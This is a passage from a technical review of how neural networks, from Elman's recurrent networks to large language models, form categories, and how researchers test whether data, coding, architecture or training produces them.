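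Human concepts serve purposes other than short description, including causal reasoning and flexible generalization, and Shani and colleagues suggest that this is why people's categories look inefficient. In support, they report that *L* did not predict how well those 13 models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was −0.20, but with so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. More importantly, a test of models cannot show what makes human categories useful to people.

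In studies of color words, which measure how well a listener can identify a color, human vocabularies instead come close to the best trade-off. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) argue in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that human-like categories can emerge in a language model through the same principle, although several leading models in their study ended up with simpler systems. People can therefore look efficient or inefficient depending on whether the measure includes what they use their categories for.

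A fairer comparison would also score both sets of groups in a space built from people's similarity judgments. If the models' groups still had the lower *L* there, running k-means in the models' own space could not explain the difference.

### What changes with size and training

Shani and colleagues found no overall relation between a model's size and how well its groups matched human categories when the items were in English. When they machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did better. They suggest that small models had been trained on too little text in those languages, which would make the amount of relevant training text more important than size itself.

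Model size made only a small difference to the typicality correlations. On the list of 552 items, the correlation for the input vectors was 0.06 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 0.10 in one with 8 billion and 0.16 in one with 70 billion. In the Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, it stayed between 0.12 and 0.14.

The type of training seems to matter more. Encoders also matched human categories better than decoders in a comparison of four model families with similar training text. The text alone is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though the families also differ in other ways.

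To find out when the categories appear, the researchers examined 57 copies of OLMo-7B, a decoder from 2024, saved between about 4 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens into training. The match with human categories rose from almost nothing at step 1,000 to about 0.45 by step 100,000, roughly 80 percent of its final value. Over the remaining 457,000 steps, it improved slowly and unevenly, while the layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

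The low match at step 1,000 is useful evidence because the model had barely been trained by then, so it serves as a control. If the test sentence, the word pieces or the architecture alone had produced the categories, the match should already have been high.

These results cover only the first stage of training. The study includes models that developers had trained further, but doesn't compare them with the same models before that training. It therefore cannot show whether learning from human feedback brings a model's categories closer to people's.

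## Does the structure come from the data, the coding, the architecture or the training?

OLMo-7B's categories appeared only as it trained, so training mattered. But training adjusts the weights to fit a body of text, using an input coding and an architecture that engineers chose beforehand. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one while holding the others fixed, or by looking for the same categories where one is missing.

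### Classes written into the corpus

An obvious objection to Elman's word simulation is that the classes he found in the hidden layer were ones he had written into the templates of his sentence generator.

This objection leaves a narrower claim, that Elman designed the classes into the training data but not into the network. The network never received the templates or the names of the classes, and nothing in its units, starting weights or learning rule referred to nouns. As Elman put it, "the composition of those classes must itself be learned." If he had listed *rock* among the human nouns, the same network would have placed *rock* next to *man*.

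Some of the structure was also only implicit in the templates. The generator did not need a list of all the nouns or all the verbs. The split between nouns and verbs at the top of the tree reflects the word order of the templates, which all begin with a noun followed by a verb.

The simulation therefore shows that a network can recover classes from word order when the sentences contain them. It can't show that ordinary language contains them in a recoverable form, because no one spoke or wrote those 10,000 sentences.

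### What ordinary speech contains

Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, looked for word classes in real speech without using a neural network. They used over 2.5 million words from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with and around children. The words were spoken by more than 3,000 adults, and the researchers left in false starts, ungrammatical sentences and made-up words.

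For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after it. This gave every word a list of 600 counts. They compared the lists by rank correlation, clustered the words hierarchically, and cut the tree at a fixed level to get separate groups.

They then checked the groups against a dictionary database that gave each word's most common class. Accuracy is the share of word pairs in the same group that also belong to the same class. Completeness is the share of word pairs in the same class that the method also put in the same group. To find the scores expected by chance, they kept the group sizes the same and assigned words to the groups at random.

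| Positions counted | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance | Completeness | Completeness by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next word | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| two words before | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| two before and two after | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The article names the scores in the last row in the opposite order, apparently by mistake. Chance accuracy depends only on the sizes of the classes, and two words picked at random from the researchers' list share a class about 26 percent of the time, mostly because so many are nouns.

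Completeness is low partly because the method divided the verbs more finely than the categories used for scoring. It put most of them into three large groups, one of which consisted of forms like *eating* and *walking*. A person might well accept that division, but every pair of verbs it separates counts as a miss. The largest group overall contained 317 words, nearly all of them nouns, and food words lay close together within it.

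These scores are a best case. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the tree, and they chose rank correlation because it gave the most satisfactory results. When they counted 500 neighboring words instead of 150, accuracy fell to 0.40 and completeness to 0.44, compared with 0.21 and 0.30 by chance. The scores therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices, but no choice of cut or measure could have produced an accuracy of 0.79 if the speech had contained no information about word classes.

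The words before a word were more informative than the words after it. This matters for recurrent networks because their context units automatically carry the preceding words forward, even though the networks are trained to predict the next word.

Redington and colleagues also describe a comparison by Nick Chater and Conkey, who clustered the averaged hidden patterns of a simple recurrent network and, separately, counts of which word followed each word in its training data. The two classifications were almost the same. For small artificial languages, then, the averaged hidden patterns seem to contain little information about word classes that is not also in the counts.

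Word classes are also only part of a language. Steedman (1999) argues that simple recurrent networks have more in common with part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, than with grammars. Redington and Chater, in *Probabilistic and distributional approaches to language acquisition*, call such statistical cues partial and say that a learner must combine them with other information. Still, there is good evidence that real data at least contain noun-like and verb-like groups that no researcher planted, which arise because speakers follow the grammar of English.

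### Answers hidden in the inputs

A researcher can also build categories into the numbers that represent each input. In *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, Lachter and Bever (1988) argued that some then-recent connectionist models of language had rule-based representations built in, while others relied on arbitrary devices and architectures that imitated the effect of rules.

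For example, the regular English past tense ending usually sounds like *d* after a voiced consonant, as in *begged*, and like *t* after a voiceless one, as in *walked*. Suppose a network has to output +1 for *d* and −1 for *t*, and its training verbs all end in *g* or *k*.

| Final consonant | Output if one input unit codes voicing | Output if each consonant has its own unit |
|---|---|---|
| *g* (trained) | +1 | +1 |
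| *k* (trained) | −1 | −1 |
| *v* (new) | +1 | 0 |
| *f* (new) | −1 | 0 |

A network with a voicing unit learns a single weight of 1 and handles *saved* and *laughed* correctly without having seen any verb like them. If each consonant has its own unit instead, the weights for *v* and *f* stay at their starting value of 0, so the network has no answer for these verbs. The first network's apparent discovery of a rule about voiced consonants depends on the programmer having already sorted the consonants by voicing. The best-known network for the past tense, which Rumelhart and McClelland published in 1986, used phonetic features of this kind.

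The coding did not supply the categories in Elman's word simulation, because he used the same orthogonal codes for the inputs and the targets. In his simulation with *ba*, *dii* and *guuu*, the coding could have supplied the consonant category, because one of the six bits marked consonants.

Rumelhart's network of living things is an intermediate case. Each living thing had its own input unit, so the inputs didn't indicate which things were similar, but a person had chosen which features to list as targets. The network represented the canary and the salmon similarly because someone had recorded that both can move. If the list had contained colors and sizes instead, the network would have learned different categories.

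Large language models are closer to Elman's word simulation, since training determines the vector for each token. The coding can still provide a little information about which words belong together. If the program that splits text into tokens gives *jumping* and *walking* the same final piece, the two words already share part of their input before training.

### Groups that exist before training

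Lachter and Bever's complaint about architectures is harder to assess from a description of the network, because an architecture can favor certain groups without anyone intending it to. The best test is to compare the trained network with an untrained one. Kolen reported that randomly generated recurrent networks show a surprising amount of clustering. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková explain the source of this clustering in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

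Suppose that a recurrent network could be in either of two hidden states, **x** or **y**, when the word *s* arrives. If the network's weights are small enough, the two resulting states are closer together than the original ones:

|*fₛ*(**x**) − *fₛ*(**y**)| ≤ *C* |**x** − **y**|

Here *fₛ* is the network's update for the word *s*, and *C* is a constant below 1. Each further word the two histories share multiplies the limit by *C*, so after *r* shared words the states can be at most *Cʳ* times as far apart as they were at first.

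We can estimate *C* for the networks in their experiments, which had 16 hidden units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Random weights of that size can stretch a difference between two states by a factor of up to about 2.3. The S-shaped function has a slope of at most ¼, so it then shrinks the difference by a factor of at least four. Multiplying 2.3 by ¼ gives a *C* of about 0.58. After three shared words, less than a fifth of the original difference can remain, and after five, at most about 7 percent.

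The guarantee is weaker for a network as large as Elman's. With 150 hidden units and the same range of weights, the greatest possible stretch is about 7, so some differences could grow. A typical difference would still shrink at each step, to about 0.88 of its size or less.

An untrained network of this kind therefore groups its inputs by recent history. Histories that end in the same word lie close together, and those that share their last two words lie closer still. A Markov model also relies on recent history, since it predicts the next symbol from only the last few symbols.

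These groups can also be used to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Tiňo and colleagues run a sequence through a recurrent network, divide the hidden patterns into groups, and count which symbol follows each group. They use these counts to estimate the probabilities of the next symbol. The method works even when the network's weights are still random. According to a later review by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, the resulting predictor is comparable to an efficient kind of Markov model. The main difference is that the Markov model uses a longer history when doing so changes the prediction, while the untrained network makes finer distinctions wherever many histories have the same ending.

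Tiňo and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare every trained recurrent network with such a predictor to see how much training has added. In Elman's language, two pairs of histories would be especially useful for separating the effects of architecture from those of learning.

| Histories | Same last word? | Same likely next words? | Before training | After successful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
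| *man* and *boy*, each starting a sentence | no | yes | no closer than other pairs of words | close together |
| *lion eat* and *man eat* | yes | no | close together | farther apart |

The architecture alone can explain why two occurrences of *eat* lie near each other, but not why *man* and *boy* do when they start a sentence, unless averaging over contexts has created the resemblance. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that, in their small grammar, activation patterns grouped by current letter before training and by likely next letter afterward.

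Kolen went further and concluded that cluster analysis is never justified for recurrent networks because it fails to show how they perform their task. The before-and-after comparison suggests that this goes too far. A single tree from a trained network is poor evidence, but the difference between trees made before and after training shows what changed.

### Readable features in random transformers

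Similar problems affect the newer tools for studying large language models. A popular one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden patterns by combining a few features at a time from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this tool to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and to several versions of the same models that had learned nothing or almost nothing. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they replaced every weight except the trained token vectors. A third was the model before its first training step.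 As a further check, they took the trained model and replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

To score the features automatically, they sampled 100 from each sparse autoencoder and had a language model explain each one from examples of text that activated it. The language model then saw examples with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1.

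In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise stayed near 0.5. Random weights were therefore enough to produce features that a language model could describe, as long as each token had the same vector every time it appeared.

However, the features of the trained and random models differed in how widely they spread their activation over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured as entropy. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models, because many features there responded to just one or a few tokens, and it did not rise in the same way.

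This resembles the result for recurrent networks, where random weights preserved the identity of the latest word. A feature for the word *bread* is easy to describe but requires no learning, so a feature for food in general would be better evidence of a learned category. Entropy alone can't identify such a feature, because a feature that responded to eight unrelated words would score just as high. The version with fresh noise had the least structure, yet its entropy was also consistently high.

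The finding has limits. The random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers. Another study found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because each concept appears in only a small part of a text, so the inputs already have the sparse form that the tool is designed to detect.

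The choice of control also affects the result. On several measures, the versions with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the actual model before training did. Training changes the overall size of the weights, and some measures respond to that size even when the weights contain nothing learned.

### Relations that training does not reach

If training produces the categories, how they extend to new cases should depend on what the network was trained on. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the categories do not extend nearly far enough in an important type of network, which has very little innate structure and learns everything by back-propagation. He stressed that he was not against connectionism in general.

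His argument concerns relations such as "the output is the same as the input." Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but is trained only on even ones, which always end in 0. A person who has seen 0010 copied as 0010 and 1100 as 1100 would expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network usually gives 1110.

The network fails to copy the last digit because the last input unit was off throughout training, so the weights leading from it never changed. The weights leading into the last output unit did change, but only in ways that kept that unit off. The network learned to copy each of the other digits separately, and none of that learning carried over to the last one. Adding hidden units doesn't solve the problem, because each output unit still has its own incoming weights.

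Elman's coding gives each word its own unit, which avoids Lachter and Bever's charge because it builds in no similarity between words. It also means that a word absent from training has only untrained weights, like the consonant *v* in the past-tense example. Features shared between words would help the network generalize, but they would also build in part of the structure it is supposed to learn.

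Elman replied in a 1998 paper with a network that came to predict *boy* as a possible direct object, although *boy* had never been one in training. But *boy* had been the correct next word elsewhere in the training sentences, so the network had been trained to switch on its output unit in those contexts. In Marcus's example, the last output unit had never been on during training. The two results are compatible, because a network can combine familiar words in new ways and still fail on an element for which it has no trained weights.

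Transformers change the problem because attention can move a token's vector from one position to another. If a model uses the same vectors for its inputs and outputs, it can learn a general copying operation from some tokens and apply it to others. Even if a token's vector is still random, the copied vector will match that token's output weights better than any other token's, because random vectors in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal. It is debatable whether such a model is the kind Marcus criticized, since it learns by back-propagation but attention gives it a built-in mechanism for handling arbitrary items.

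Evidence from large models suggests that it still matters whether attention can move an item from the prompt or the model has to rely on a fact stored in its weights. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues further trained language models on invented statements, such as one naming a person as the composer of a piece of music. The models could then answer questions that began with the person's name but not ones that began with the piece. When the statement was in the prompt instead, models could use it in either direction.

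### Do separately trained networks agree?

If two networks with different random starting weights form the same categories, the starting weights probably did not determine them. Laakso and Cottrell's color networks formed the same categories from different starting weights, even across different input codings, but their shared labels and similar inputs could still explain the agreement.

Two networks can agree about which inputs are alike without having learned anything. A layer of random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, and it does so more accurately the more units it has. For a simple linear layer with *n* hidden units, the typical error in a squared distance is √(2/*n*) of its value, which is 82 percent with 3 units, 12 percent with 150, and 2 percent with 5,000. Two wide networks could therefore agree closely before any training. Laakso and Cottrell's three-unit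 networks were too small for random weights to preserve distances well, which makes their result more convincing.

Orthogonal input codes are all equally far apart, so they contain no similarities for a network to copy. Two untrained networks should therefore agree only by chance about which isolated words are similar, and any strong agreement after training must come from the data or the task.

The task alone can be enough to determine the structure. If two image classifiers reach complete neural collapse on the same ten labels, the distances between their classes match perfectly, even if the labels are unrelated to the images. But networks that perform equally well can also differ in structure, as three-unit networks trained on the table of four living things could.

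In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks become larger and more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when some learn from text and others from images. They proposed that the networks are converging on a single statistical model of the world that produced both kinds of data.

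Huh and colleagues measured agreement by finding an item's nearest neighbors in each of two networks and counting how many were the same. Scores between language and vision models were higher for more capable language models, but the highest was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbors. If a test has 1,000 items and counts ten neighbors for each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The agreement was therefore well above chance but far from complete, and they acknowledged that it was unclear how to interpret a score of that size.

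In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues found some support for the idea. They trained a network to translate one text model's vectors into another's without telling it which vectors stood for the same text. This can succeed only if the two sets of vectors have similar shapes. But the models had all learned from text, and much of that text probably overlapped, so the result is better evidence for a shared shape than for a shared model of reality.

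In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity tend to give higher scores to wider and deeper networks even when there is no correspondence between them. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling which items were paired. Much of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the points then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near neighbors, but no longer in how far apart those neighbors were.

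## What do a network's outputs reveal about its categories?

Counting shared neighbors requires access to a network's hidden patterns. Psychologists have no such access to infants, so they infer an infant's categories from behavior. Researchers can do the same with networks, including closed models.

### Reading categories from behavior

The simplest method is to count how often a network confuses one item with another. When the ImageNet classifier described earlier mislabeled an animal, it usually chose another animal. An accurate network makes few mistakes, but its probabilities carry similar information. If it gives a photograph of a cat 0.90 for *cat*, 0.09 for *dog* and 0.01 for *truck*, it classifies the photograph correctly and also rates *dog* nine times as likely as *truck*. Neither measure reflects similarity alone, because networks also tend to favor classes that were common in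 training.

Typical items should also get stronger responses. In the deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues, a mode's contribution to an output is proportional to the item's typicality on that mode. In the earlier three-bird example, the penguin was 0.37 times as typical as the sparrow, so a network that has learned only the strongest mode gives *feathers* an output of 1.11 for the sparrow and 0.41 for the penguin. Once the network learns the second mode, both outputs reach the correct value of 1 and the typicality effect disappears from them, although the penguin is still less typical on the first mode. New items are therefore a better test, as they were for Baetu and Shultz's networks.

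Researchers can also teach a network one property of a new item and check its other outputs. Saxe and colleagues imagine teaching a network that an unfamiliar thing, a *blick*, can move. Training adjusts only the weights from the blick's input unit to the hidden layer, until the output for *move* is 1. In the network fully trained on the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the blick's other outputs are then 0.79 for *grow*, 0.50 for both *fly* and *swim*, −0.10 for both *bark* and *petals*, and −0.21 for *roots*. These are roughly the properties of the prototype animal, which half flies and half swims, though the network was taught only that the blick can move.

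### Cats, dogs and infants

In 1993, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz showed infants aged three to four months 12 photographs of cats, two at a time. Infants tend to look longer at unfamiliar things. These infants then looked longer at a new dog than at a new cat, which suggests they had formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. Infants who had seen 12 dogs showed no preference between a new dog and a new cat. In control tests, infants could tell members of the same category apart, looked longer at a bird after seeing either cats or dogs, and had no initial preference for dogs over cats.

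In *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000) modeled infants' category learning with an autoencoder. They proposed that an infant keeps looking at a picture while building an internal representation of it, and stops when the representation matches the picture. The network's counterpart to looking time is its reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and its inputs.

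The networks received ten measurements of each animal, such as leg length, ear length and nose width, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than the photographs themselves. Each network had ten input units, eight hidden units and ten output units. It trained on 12 animals from one category, two at a time, with 250 weight updates for each pair. The researchers then tested it on the six remaining animals from each category, and averaged the results over 50 networks with different random starting weights.

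New members of the trained category produced slightly more error than the trained animals, but much less than before training. As with the infants, networks trained on cats produced more error for new dogs than for new cats, while networks trained on dogs produced about the same error for both. Dogs might have been harder to learn in a fixed number of updates, so the researchers trained more networks until every output was within 0.2 of its target. The table gives the errors of these networks, including some trained on a mixture of cats and dogs.

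| Trained on | Error for a new cat | Error for a new dog |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cats | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 12 dogs | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 8 cats and 4 dogs | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 dogs and 4 cats | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The asymmetry arises because the dogs in the data vary more than the cats. Nose width averages 0.53 for the dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.24 for the cats, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An average cat is 1.5 standard deviations from the dogs' mean, but an average dog is 4.1 standard deviations from the cats' mean. Across all ten traits, 9 of the 18 cats fell within two standard deviations of the dogs' means, while 2 of the 18 dogs fell that close to the cats' means.

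The asymmetry requires the dogs to vary more than the cats and the cats' values to lie mostly inside the dogs' range. If the cats' values ran from 0 to 0.25 and the dogs' from 0.5 to 1, the dogs would still vary more, but each kind of network would make large errors on the other animal.

A program that stored only the mean and spread of each trait could produce a similar asymmetry without any hidden units. Mareschal and colleagues answered the objection that the data explain everything by noting, correctly, that no one can predict behavior from data without knowing the mechanism that processes them. But more than one mechanism could produce this behavior. They also inferred the networks' internal categories from the errors instead of examining the patterns in the hidden units.

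After mixed training, the networks showed the same asymmetry as before. The researchers tested whether infants would show it too, or whether seeing a few dogs among the cats would help them separate the two. Half of the 48 infants saw eight cats and four dogs, and the other half saw eight dogs and four cats. After seeing mainly cats, infants spent 58 percent of their looking time on a new dog, significantly more than half. After seeing mainly dogs, they spent 48 percent on a new cat, which did not differ significantly from half.

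These results fit the model but are weaker evidence than they appear. The infants who saw mainly dogs spent the other 52 percent of their time looking at the new dog, so the two groups differed by only 6 percentage points in how much they looked at dogs. With 24 infants in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. A slight preference for dogs among all the infants could also have produced much the same results. The best reason to reject that explanation is the 1993 control, which found no such preference.

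### Identical outputs from different categories

A linear network with one hidden layer shows why outputs can be a poor guide to hidden patterns. Its output is

**y** = **W**₂**W**₁**x**

where **W**₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and **W**₂ those out of it. Let **Q** be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit. Then

(**W**₂**Q**⁻¹)(**QW**₁)**x** = **W**₂**W**₁**x**

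Multiplying by **Q** changes the hidden patterns, and **Q**⁻¹ reverses the change before it can reach the output.

Suppose that a network with two hidden units has to indicate whether a robin, a penguin and an airplane are alive and whether they fly. In the simplest solution, the first hidden unit is on for living things, the second is on for flying things, and each passes its activation to one output. We can then insert either of two matrices, written here with a semicolon between rows:

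**Q** = [3, 0; 0, 1], with **Q**⁻¹ = [⅓, 0; 0, 1]

**Q** = [1, 0; 0, 3], with **Q**⁻¹ = [1, 0; 0, ⅓]

| Item | Outputs (alive, flies) | Hidden pattern, first **Q** | Hidden pattern, second **Q** |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| penguin | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| airplane | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

With the first matrix, the robin lies 1 from the penguin and 3 from the airplane, and with the second these distances are swapped. Hierarchical clustering would therefore group the robin with the penguin, the other animal, in the first network and with the airplane, the other flying thing, in the second, even though the two networks give identical outputs for every possible input.

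If two items produce different outputs, their hidden patterns must differ, because the output layer receives only those patterns as input.

Teaching the networks a new fact can reveal the difference between them. Suppose both learn that the robin has a new property, and training changes only the weights into a new output unit, which start at zero. The first network then extends the property to the penguin with a strength of 0.9 and to the airplane with a strength of 0.1. In the second network, these strengths are reversed. How a network generalizes a new property is therefore better evidence about its hidden categories than the answers it already gives.

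*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. Fitting the data this well constrains the hidden-layer patterns so little that, in one example, the patterns for the items in a hierarchy form the shape of an elephant.

Outputs constrain the hidden patterns much more in networks with the smallest possible weights. In the robin example, the squared weights of either altered network add up to 21.1, whereas the minimum for the same outputs is about 5.5. At that minimum, the robin is equally far from the penguin and the airplane. Saxe and colleagues showed that all networks with the smallest weights for a task have the same table of hidden similarities, measured as dot products between patterns. Squaring that table as a matrix gives the table of output similarities.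 We could therefore calculate such a network's hidden similarities from its outputs alone, though not the activation of any particular unit.

Training from small random weights tends to come close to this minimum, while training from large ones may not. Braun and colleagues also found that if a network's outputs have to withstand random noise in its weights, the similarities between its hidden patterns must depend on the task. Withstanding noisy inputs or doing well on new data does not require this, so a good test score is not evidence that hidden patterns match the task.

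The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden patterns for 1,024 images, taken together, resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training images stayed the same. The researchers forced this arrangement on the network, so the result shows that it is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

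### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training often produces badly organized hidden patterns. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's color, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs.

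One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. The researchers gave a second network the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull. The two skulls look identical. Each hidden unit also has an activation for every pixel, so the researchers could display each unit's activations as a picture too.

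In the evolved network, the hidden units become symmetrical in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the skull's eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. Both networks therefore group matching pixels on the left and right sides of the skull by their outputs, but only the evolved network also groups them by their hidden patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas doing so in the trained network distorted the picture.

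Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and features that should vary independently affect one another (entangled). They also examined principal components and changed the weights in random directions to check that the disorder did not depend on looking at individual units, and they got similar results.

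The difference between the networks may be due as much to Picbreeder as to gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures with interesting variations, which favors networks where small changes alter the picture in ways that look meaningful. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper, and results from a network that draws one skull cannot establish how a language model is organized.

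Later work suggests that the disorder is avoidable. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but added a second network to compress the first one's hidden activations, and trained the first to make them easier to compress. Networks with and without this addition drew nearly identical butterflies, but the addition made the hidden patterns more regular.

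Lehman and Stanley, two of the original researchers, tested whether such differences affect later behavior in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They made two kinds of networks that compute the absolute value of a number. They built one kind by hand so that a single weight could set the slope for both positive and negative numbers, and trained the other from random weights. They then trained both kinds on positive numbers only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times. Outputs for negative numbers got only slightly worse in the hand-built networks, but deteriorated much faster in those trained from random weights.

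This test is better at detecting entanglement than fracture. A network with separate weights for positive and negative numbers would also pass, because training on positive numbers would not change the weight for negative numbers. Checking halfway through a cycle would reveal the separate weights, because the slope for negative numbers would still be 1 instead of 0.25.

The evolved picture networks also forgot less than trained ones when Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained them on part of an image, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, all the networks forgot badly. Adding spare hidden units to the evolved networks, without altering the original picture, made them forget more. Most of the retraining targets came from varying a weight in the evolved networks, which could have given them an unfair advantage, but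 they also forgot less on two targets made with an image-editing model.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent under observation and still differ under intervention. Retraining is an intervention that can expose such a difference even to someone who sees only the outputs.

### Asking a language model and measuring it

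We can ask a language model about its categories in words, for example how typical a bird a penguin is. We can also measure the probability it gives to *bird* after *A penguin is a*. The table below shows invented probabilities for three birds.

| Text so far | *bird* | *mammal* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A robin is a* | 0.40 | 0.004 | 100 |
| *A penguin is a* | 0.20 | 0.010 | 20 |
| *An ostrich is a* | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 |

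The ostrich is the least typical bird when typicality is measured by the probability of the word *bird*. But much of the remaining probability may belong to words like *large* and *flightless*, which are consistent with its being a bird. Comparing the probability of *bird* with that of a rival category reduces this problem, and by that measure the ostrich is as clearly a bird as the robin.

A model asked directly about penguins could say they are unusual birds without treating them as unusual in any other task. It could be repeating what people have often written about penguins, or the typicality ratings that psychologists have published. A model could also distinguish categories in its predictions without being able to describe the distinction when asked. In Jian and Manning's 2026 study, GPT-2 small's predictions distinguished verbs like *give* from verbs like *go*, although the model was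 trained to predict text, not to answer questions about verb classes.

Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the category. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Dong and colleagues that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after changes that did not affect their meaning. A single wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's stated judgment. It would help to ask in several ways, and to check whether the ratings agree with the probabilities and with how far the model extends a new fact about robins to other birds. Agreement would be more convincing than any single result because the methods have different weaknesses.

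Even if a network's answers agreed, that would not establish that one internal category produced them all. Kumar and colleagues describe an older case where GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals instead of nine in all three. They treat this as a sign that the model had no single mechanism for counting. Three trials per question are weak evidence, and they acknowledge that such errors become subtler or disappear in larger models. They add that the internal disorder might remain even then, which means that correct answers cannot refute their hypothesis.

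For many purposes, a model's outputs are enough. Researchers can test whether a model can count animals, or whether it labels penguins as birds, by giving it a wide range of examples and reporting how often it succeeds. To find out whether it counts chickens and pencils with the same mechanism, they could train it on a new counting rule using only pencils and see whether it also applies the rule to chickens. If it did, that would suggest a shared mechanism, but identifying the mechanism would require examining and altering the model's internal activations.

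## What do a network's internal activations reveal about its categories?

Two networks can give identical outputs and still group the same inputs differently in their hidden layers. Researchers who can record the hidden activations do not have to infer the grouping from behavior. But most methods of analysis return some structure for any set of activations, whether or not the network depends on it.

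### When is a tree informative?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, analyzed the hidden-unit activations of NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. NETtalk received seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units, and its 26 output units represented properties of the sound such as voicing and stress. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced like *k*, the researchers averaged the hidden activations over all the words that contained it. Clustering the resulting 79 averages gave a tree that completely separated vowels from consonants. Lower in the tree, vowels clustered mainly by letter and consonants more by sound.

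Three networks that started from different random weights produced nearly the same tree, although their final weights were completely different. The output coding alone could have produced the split between vowels and consonants. Every vowel switched on a unit for vowel height, which almost no consonant did, and vowels and consonants had different stress codes, so a network that reproduced these targets had to treat the two kinds of sound differently. The grouping of vowels by letter could exist even before training, because two pronunciations of *a* shared the same input unit. The grouping of consonants by sound is better evidence of learning, since different letters with similar sounds had separate input units.

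Clustering software draws a tree for any set of points. Suppose four patterns lie along a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, and the software measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members, as it did for NETtalk. It joins the first two patterns, then the last two, and finally the two pairs. The tree shows two categories, although the patterns are almost evenly spaced. If the second pattern moves from 1 to 1.15, the middle two join first and the original pairs disappear. With patterns at 0, 1, 10 and 11, the same move leaves both pairs intact.

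A branch is therefore more believable if it survives small changes in the data and joins its neighbor at a much greater distance than its own members join one another. In the first example, the pairs form at distances of 1 and 1.2 and merge at 3.3. In the last, they form at 1 and merge at 11. If training produced the branch, an untrained copy of the network should not have it.

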